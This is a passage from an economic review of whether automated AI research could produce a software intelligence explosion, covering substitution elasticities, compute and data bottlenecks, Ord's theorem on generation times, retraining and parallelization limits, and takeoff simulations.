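H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute for running AI systems, and c sets how much of it one AI researcher needs. Each AI researcher can fully replace a human one. Only software quality changes, because chips and human staff are fixed. In the notation used here, software quality grows explosively under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β. This is the familiar condition r > 1.
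- If σ is 1, (1−γ) × λ must be greater than β, because only the labour part of research effort grows.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition is so strict because F approaches a ceiling, and a growing AI workforce eventually adds nothing. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The condition for σ = 1 is also strict. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, labour would need a weight of more than 72%, over twice its estimated share of research spending.

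These conditions describe long-run growth. Even with σ below 1, progress can speed up for a while before compute limits it. In the example above, if λ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the speed-up can never exceed twofold. At σ = 0.9, it could be large enough that people outside the laboratory would at first notice little difference from an explosion.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. A company that minimizes its costs uses more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ measures how strongly it responds.

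The dataset has 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. The staff figures include people who do no research.

The first version of the estimate treats raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, so the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is high, at 2.58. On this estimate, compute and labour look like good substitutes, and a software explosion is possible if r is above 1.

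The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The input is then the number of such experiments that a company can afford:

useful experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for researchers extrapolating from smaller experiments. If they can learn as much from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training runs, x is 1,000. Because the largest training runs grew so quickly, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. Companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests that staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

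| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, which is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the middle column is below the threshold of 1. Even if raw compute is the correct input, the finding that σ is above 1 depends on how they price compute.

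The raw-compute version also fails a test from the same paper. If this version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero.

The near-frontier version has its own serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same σ, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, because their assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues casts doubt on the ratio. It puts 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute in experiments and 10% in final training runs, which is nine to one rather than the one to three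 that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and that seems right. But the two versions narrow the disagreement to whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest AI systems do, which researchers could measure.

### Ways around a shortage of compute

AI researchers might learn to get more out of small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that people can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

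In Whitfill and Wu's model, better extrapolation raises x. A single increase, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the number of useful experiments is still fixed afterwards. The bottleneck goes away only if x keeps rising along with software quality. Whitfill and Wu do not calculate the minimum rate, but their equation implies that if σ is below 1, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, each doubling of software quality would have to raise the number of useful experiments by at least 65%. There is no published estimate to compare with this figure.

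Software progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this may not help. If better algorithms double what a given amount of compute can do, they improve experiments and the largest training runs equally, so researchers can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. A laboratory could use some of the gain to make its largest runs smaller, which would free compute for experiments but slow improvement in its best system.

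Some research needs little or no compute. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. AI could concentrate on such improvements, but some can yield only limited gains. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient.

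Improving one part of a system helps less and less if another part stays the same. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute used by that process to zero, the total falls by only half.

### Baumol's cost disease

The same limit exists in whole economies. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farms produce far more per worker than they used to, but people do not buy proportionally more food when it gets cheaper, so farming's share of spending has fallen towards zero. Improvements in farming now add little to total growth. Many services are harder to improve, and their share has risen.

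Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argued that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good machines become at everything else. Of the two Joneses, Charles devised the research equation and Benjamin later reviewed Davidson's report.

In their model, the economy combines many tasks with σ below 1. People do each task until it is automated, after which capital does it. Automation has two opposite effects on the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Machines do more tasks, which raises the share, but the output of those tasks becomes cheap, which lowers it. Aghion and his colleagues show that the two can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate, with long-run growth in income per person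 of

growth rate = x / (1 − σ)

where x is now the yearly rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2%, and automating 5% a year gives 10%, provided that investment supplies enough machines. In their example, people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are the scarce ones.

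The example shows that near-complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth. We can't use it to predict growth from AI, because Aghion and colleagues chose x. They wrote that economists did not know enough about automation to say how it would change.

### Weak links

Charles Jones has since centred his work on AI on the tasks that hold back the rest, which he calls weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people with a desktop computer have about 100 million times as many transistors as they had access to in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds that someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected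 an unrecognisable economy, but US growth stayed at about 2% a year.

This is good evidence that computing is a poor substitute for the work around it. It is weaker evidence about AI, which may also learn to do that work, such as choosing the matrix.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

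(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling from the thousandfold example applies here too. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by less than a fifth. It rises by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

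The cognitive example understates the gain because it assumes the displaced workers do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the same production function with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%, which is still small given infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Jones applied the argument to research. According to Jones and Tonetti, he studied how AI's effect depends on the share of research costs spent on the tasks it takes over, and suggested that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite his paper for a similar point about AI laboratories, that each addition of compute for AI researchers is worth less if this compute grows much faster than the human staff. In a laboratory where coding made up half of research costs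 and σ was 0.5, free and instant coding would at most double the pace of research if the staff did not move to other tasks.

### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. One version assumes that trends in American private business since 1950 continue, and the other assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

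| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve at a task than people do | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Tasks left to people, initial rate of decline | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
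| Long run, if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

On the private-business path, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The long-run growth rate of 19% a year is far above any in history, but the economy takes well over a century to get close to it.

Jones and Tonetti repeat each simulation, once assuming that machines can never do some tasks and once assuming that every task is automated by a definite date. In the first case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In the second, growth explodes. In the private-business simulation, the two cases are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so growth data from that period could not be used to tell which one was coming.

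The computer-industry path also shows how much bottlenecks can delay an explosion. With a growth rate of 4.2% and a feedback term of 1.06, the simple formula puts a singularity 23 years away. Jones and Tonetti's full simulation puts it almost 40 years away, because the weak links have to disappear first.

These paths depend on rough measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly machines had taken over tasks by asking ChatGPT to list tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this measurement heroic. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They chose the 0.5% figure for human improvement partly by introspection, and they mark the paper as preliminary.

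The structure of the model matters more for AI research than these numbers do. Research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same pace. But the software loop depends on AI automating AI research long before it can do most other jobs. The simulations therefore provide evidence about economic growth under gradual automation, but very little about how fast AI capability could rise inside a laboratory.

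### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

The need for human work sets a permanent limit only if some tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti reach the same conclusion with a model in which the feedback between ideas and automation eventually overcomes the bottleneck, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Automating the last few tasks raises the ceiling enormously. The table uses Aghion and colleagues' production function and assumes that a fixed number of people work only on the tasks machines cannot do, that all tasks matter equally, and that machines are infinitely productive at the tasks they can do.

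| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum output, σ = 0.3 | Maximum output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 10,000 times |
| None | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Cutting the share of tasks that AI cannot do from 50% to 10% raises the ceiling tenfold or more. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling by a further factor of 27 or 100, depending on σ. Two people who agree on σ can therefore disagree by that much about the ceiling if one expects AI to stop at 90% of tasks and the other expects it to reach 99%.

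The history of automation supports this reply as much as it supports the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the old ones. Most of the growth depended on automating new tasks rather than on improving machines at old ones, so automating tasks faster should speed up growth.

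If σ is 0.3 and people improve by 0.5% a year, the formula requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by about 21% a year for the whole economy to grow by 30% a year. This is twelve times the rate in the private-business simulation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, mainly because it expects automation sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to their views of bottlenecks.

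Inside AI laboratories, the share of work not yet automated seems to be shrinking much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August this had risen to 26%. If that pace continued, the remaining share would halve about once a year. But people still supervised the 26%, and AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days. Anthropic's estimate suggests that a rate based on the last 70 years is too low for AI research, but five months of data from one company can't show whether the last tasks will be automated as quickly.

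*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a newer model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two colleagues, in which growth can reach a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues add that this result covers research on both software and hardware, and that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

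### Training data

Data could also become the scarce input. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet and on demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI systems already do better.

How much a shortage of data matters depends on what drove past progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who found that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the same data, so a shortage should not hold them back. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what looks like better algorithms is actually better data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering poor text out of the training set, may be possible only once.

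AI systems can produce some of their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a system can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research suits this method because an agent can make a change and quickly test whether it helps. In biology, however, a test may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to keep AI's progress from spreading to the rest of science and the economy than to stop AI from improving at AI research.

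## The time one round of improvement takes

In the equations for the software loop, every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but real AI systems improve in rounds. Each round requires finding a better design, training or modifying a model, and checking it before the new model can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that generation time largely determines which kinds of explosion are possible.

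### Which equations reach infinity

Ord first replaces the power of A with a general rule:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed of improvement at each level of A, and it has to stay above zero. Each small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A), so the time needed to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Suppose A grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A), and let t* be the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. If the integral is finite, A goes to infinity at time t*. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, t* is 1. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite, so A keeps growing but is finite at every finite time.

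The rule f(A) = A × log A falls between the two. The growth rate, f(A) / A, is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach a level A grows like log(log A), which also has no limit, so A never reaches infinity. With natural logarithms, squaring A always takes about 0.69 units of time, so going from a thousand to a million takes as long as going from a million to a trillion, and A follows a double exponential. If the rule were A × (log A)² instead, each squaring would take half as long as the one before, and A would reach infinity in a finite time.

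Ord suggests that A × log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another. He admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range. If improvement were truly continuous, the case would have little practical importance.

### Rounds of fixed length

With separate rounds, the equation becomes

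A after the next round = A + f(A)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, successive rounds raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, A is 2 at that point and never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any other f, and for rounds that get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

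Doubling times can shrink even when rounds of improvement don't get any shorter. If each round in the example lasts a year, A doubles every 2.2 months in the fourth round, every 1.1 months in the fifth and every 17 days in the sixth. The doubling time falls towards zero, as it would in the approach to a singularity, but only because each round contains about twice as many doublings as the last. Ord therefore wants generation times measured separately from doubling times.

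Researchers at AI laboratories keep improving software while a model trains, so their work doesn't divide into such separate steps. Ord accounts for this with a continuous equation in which the speed of improvement depends on how good the AI was a time T earlier. If T is fixed, this equation can't produce a singularity either.

Whether the delay matters in practice depends on its length. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth equation to describe the feedback well enough. A round of AI research can last months, and the smooth equation may predict several doublings before that round is finished.

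### Ord's theorem

If the rounds keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them may fit into a finite time. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite number. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains in A add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

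Exceeding one condition, however far, can't make up for missing the other. Solomonoff's series meets both. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the machines in such a series don't need to improve exponentially. The rounds still add up to a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

The table applies the theorem to four processes, each of which starts with A at 1 and has a first round that takes one year. The second and third use Ord's rules, but the values were calculated for this report.

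| Length of round n | Change in A each round | A after four rounds | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Gains A² | 1,806, after 4 years | None |
| 1/n years | Multiplied by 2^A | A number with 620 digits, after 2.1 years | None |
| 1/n^1.01 years | Gains 1/n | 3.1, after 2.1 years | About year 101 |
| Half of the previous round | Gains 1 | 5, after 1.9 years | Year 2 |

The second process fails because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and only a finite number fit before any later date. The third process passes because its rounds get shorter very slightly faster, so all of them fit into about 101 years. Its gains shrink too, but their sum still grows without limit.

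Ord uses this pair to show that shortening the rounds matters more for a singularity than enlarging the gains. The pair also shows that a singularity has little to do with speed. In the third process, A is only about 460 one year before it becomes infinite. The second process, which has no singularity, passes that level in its third round, less than two years after the start, so people living through it would find its growth far more explosive.

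### What a rising growth rate shows

Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Growth is clearly super-exponential, and someone who used the equation with a power of A would conclude that it was hyperbolic. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, then

A = e^(0.05 × t²)

where t is in months and the percentages are continuous rates. A is then about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and 3 trillion times after two years, with no singularity at any date.

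On a hyperbolic path, one divided by the growth rate instead falls by the same amount each month. If growth is 10% in the first month and 30% in the third, it is 15% in the second, because one divided by the growth rate falls from 10 to 6.7 to 3.3. In the fourth month that value reaches zero and growth is infinite. The two paths agree in the first and third months and differ by five percentage points in the second. Existing measures of AI progress are much too noisy to detect a difference of that size reliably.

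Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole path to infinity, and fast growth later can make up for slow growth now. Ord therefore thinks that measuring feedback strength as above or below the tipping point, even precisely, gives only limited evidence about what happens later. He would also look at whether that strength is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

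In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, lasting acceleration and a finite-time singularity always occur together, because the long-run growth rate is proportional to a power of A and he assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. If each generation took some minimum time, the same returns to research could still make growth accelerate, but there would be no finite-time singularity.

### How long real rounds take

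AI can improve AI in several ways, and their generation times range from decades to seconds.

| What AI improves | Length of a round |
|---|---|
| The basic method of printing chips | Decades |
| Chip supply, through new factories and data centres | Years |
| Pretraining | Months, with training runs of about three months |
| An existing model, through post-training | Shorter, because it avoids a new pretraining run |
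| The software around a model, which prompts it and connects it to tools | Seconds at the fastest |

Ord's example of a round that lasts decades is designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Ord expects these short rounds to stop producing improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

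Chan and colleagues list slow processes such as training runs as one of the four main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, and write that there is no direct evidence on how much these processes would limit it. Post-training and more efficient training methods could help developers avoid long runs, but nobody knows how much either can help. Chan and colleagues refer readers to Ord for the theory and don't dispute his argument, but their 17-month calculation doesn't include a generation time.

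### Retraining from scratch

Tom Davidson studied the need to retrain models in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he called a rough research note with tentative conclusions. He started from a fully automated loop in which better algorithms take effect immediately. On his median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

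He then added a training run after each stage of research. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a developer must also halve the training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time, instead of a better model with the same compute. Doubling the pace therefore takes six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

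The extra doubling matters more when acceleration is fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, it would now double with every two. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings, and Davidson's rule would raise that to 3.6. With the same initial growth rate, their tenfold speed-up would then take about two years instead of 17 months.

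Davidson concludes that retraining slows an explosion without blocking it. This depends on developers being able to keep halving the training time, which would satisfy Ord's Zeno condition. Each halving requires spreading the work across enough chips at once, and Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't do that. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum. If it does, a 100-day run could, for example, shrink to a week after about four halvings and then get no shorter, though each round might still produce a more capable model.

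Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a more sudden case. In this case, AI research becomes fully automated when software is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the pace in early 2025, but developers have not shortened their training runs in advance. The model calculates how many months pass before software quality goes to infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
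|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining now makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, far more than a 20% increase. Davidson attributes the difference to the long training runs at the start, which developers would already have shortened if automation had arrived gradually. He concludes from the spreadsheet that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely if the first run takes 100 days. Large gains from post-training or from running models with less compute, which he left out, could make it faster.

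Part of the delay arises because retraining takes up half of the chips in the spreadsheet, all of which would otherwise be used for research. If progress were proportional to research effort, halving that effort would double every duration, so the loss of research compute may account for more of the delay than the wait for training.

The spreadsheet also models an easier problem than training from scratch. It adds training to one running total, and each addition immediately makes the AI researchers more productive, so software can still go to infinity. Ord's theorem would rule this out if each new model had to finish a complete training run before it could help and the runs had a minimum length.

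### How far research can run in parallel

A company with a thousand times as many researchers may not finish each round of improvement a thousand times sooner. Trammell (2026) explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that design the same algorithm have produced only one idea, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

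Most growth models account for such duplication through λ, but still allow any speed of progress if there are enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. No matter how many engineers join the team, they still have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. They could run more tests in parallel with a good simulator of the production line, but someone would have to build it first.

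He calls such tools parallelization technology. One example is software from Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(available effort, effort that researchers can use in parallel)

In the past, he thinks, the available effort was usually the smaller one. Full automation could reverse this by making AI researchers extremely plentiful.

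Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting a lasting acceleration.

Jones's equation can give a rough estimate of the effect. If the effort that researchers can use in parallel is proportional to A^φ, with φ below 1, and this limit applies from the start, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φλ−β) instead of A^(λ−β). With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, progress accelerates only if φ is above 0.72. At a φ of 0.8, the tenfold speed-up would take about five years instead of 17 months. Nobody has measured φ, so these figures are only illustrations.

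Training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but each one takes as long as before unless the chips or the methods get faster. This is a reason to expect a minimum generation time, though better technology could lower it. A laboratory also can't avoid working in sequence by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to test.

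The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers help only if they choose different problems, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. AI systems have some advantages here. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI systems replace people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, a physicist who often disagreed with Einstein. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time.

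If Trammell is right, the historical estimates of r can rule out an explosion but can't establish one. A software loop with fixed inputs still doesn't explode in his model when r is below 1, but when r is above 1, the result also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size increases.

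### Shorter rounds, then a plateau

Ord considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely limit on an explosion. If each round also improves AI by a constant proportion, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. AI again improves exponentially, but at machine speed.
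4. AI approaches some ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

The second phase can raise the growth rate only as much as the rounds can shrink. Suppose every round doubles A, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum length, A would become infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that length after about nine years and 24 doublings. A then doubles every month, 12 times as fast as at the start, and after ten years it is about 9 billion times its starting value. If the minimum were three months, growth would never be more than four times as fast as at the start.

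Ord finds it quite plausible that each round brings a constant proportional gain, but other patterns are possible. If every round added a constant amount instead, growth in the third phase would be linear. If the gains grew from round to round, progress could keep accelerating after the rounds had stopped getting shorter, as in the sequence from 1 to 11 trillion. The minimum generation time rules out a singularity, but deriving a maximum speed from it also requires an assumption about the size of each gain.

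Some phases might not happen. Davidson and Houlden's lowest guess is that software efficiency can still improve by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. In the example with a one-month minimum, software would reach that ceiling while the rounds were still getting shorter, so there would be no exponential phase at machine speed.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The energy and matter within reach are limited. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may still fall far short of what other technologies could achieve. Progress could also stop earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, or that every explosion would end at the same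 level.

Training data could impose a lower ceiling, since some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that progress would slow but not stop once AI surpassed the experts who supply its data, because developers can already use reinforcement learning to produce data of superhuman quality. The argument is convincing for tasks with clear measures of success but weaker for the unrecorded knowledge that Ord has in mind.

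A growth curve may give little warning of its ceiling. In the standard equation for growth that levels off,

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When A reaches 1% of K, the growth rate has fallen by only 1%. Less than seven doubling times later, A is at half of K and the growth rate has halved. With a doubling time of one month, the process would go from almost undisturbed exponential growth to an obvious slowdown in about half a year.

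Ord does not think these limits make rapid self-improvement safe. He considers a tenfold speed-up that neither changes the shape of the curve nor produces a singularity. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace, but safety research, company decisions and government responses might not speed up nearly as much. A three-month lead over a rival developer would be equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the human pace, which would make it more likely that one company or country gained a lasting advantage.

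## Simulations of the passage from partial to full automation

Most of the calculations so far begin on the day AI takes over all of AI research. Laboratories approach that day gradually, and the years before it determine how fast progress is going by then, how much compute developers have and how many easy improvements are left. Several groups have simulated part or all of this transition. Their central estimates of its length run from about one year to about ten, partly because they start and stop at different points.

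### From compute to automated tasks

Davidson built an early simulation of this kind in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a draft report from 2023. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the compute used to train a system multiplied by software efficiency. Ten times as much computing and algorithms ten times as good therefore count the same. The simulation repeats five steps:

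1. Spending and the efficiency of chips determine how much compute developers have.
2. Training compute times software efficiency gives effective compute.
3. Effective compute determines the share of research tasks that AI can do.
4. That share, together with the compute for experiments and for running AI, determines research effort.
5. A version of Jones's equation turns research effort into better software and better chips.

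Developers also spend more on compute as AI improves, so the feedback doesn't depend on software alone. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report.

The gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation is the most important assumption. If full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, the passage takes four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years if AI's help raises that growth to a hundredfold a year. If it needs only 100 times as much, the passage takes two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. Davidson had to judge the size of the gap, and he set the requirement for full automation by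 comparison with the human brain.

In 2023 the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

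*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, includes a similar chain in a model of the whole economy. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed it, identifies three parts: a model of AI development driven by compute, a link from effective compute to automated tasks, and a growth model in which investors decide how much to spend. When AI can do more tasks, output rises, and the extra output pays for more compute. Sudden increases in investment incur adjustment costs.

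With its median parameters, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade, even though tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back production. But the first years of the default run are hard to believe. World output grows by 23% in 2027, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The simulated world also immediately invests 20% of its output in AI, which would be more than $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that AI software can replace people at every task without robots or other equipment. Growth would be faster if the model included progress in technologies other than AI.

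Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a version of the model in which investors are uncertain and workers cannot change jobs freely. Growth is slower but still reaches 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Epoch AI adds that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks to slow the model's growth may be predetermining the result. That warning is reasonable, but the default run depends just as much on a modelling choice that Epoch AI itself doubts.

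### How much depends on the first jump

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts at full automation and keeps compute fixed. Each step doubles software quality and then updates the doubling time:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when AI labour doubles, and r falls as software approaches its ceiling. The first doubling time is Davidson and Houlden's estimate for recent years, three months, divided by the initial speed-up from full automation. Each run draws these inputs at random from Davidson and Houlden's ranges, with p between 0.15 and 0.6 and the ceiling 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of progress.

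Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute, so three years of progress with fixed compute requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. The table compares their results with a new calculation in which the pace of progress stays constant after the initial speed-up and there is no ceiling.

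| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 0% |

Removing the feedback loop hardly changes the one-year odds. With the middle values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The loop mostly makes the outcomes more extreme, since progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others, so it affects the four-month odds much more.

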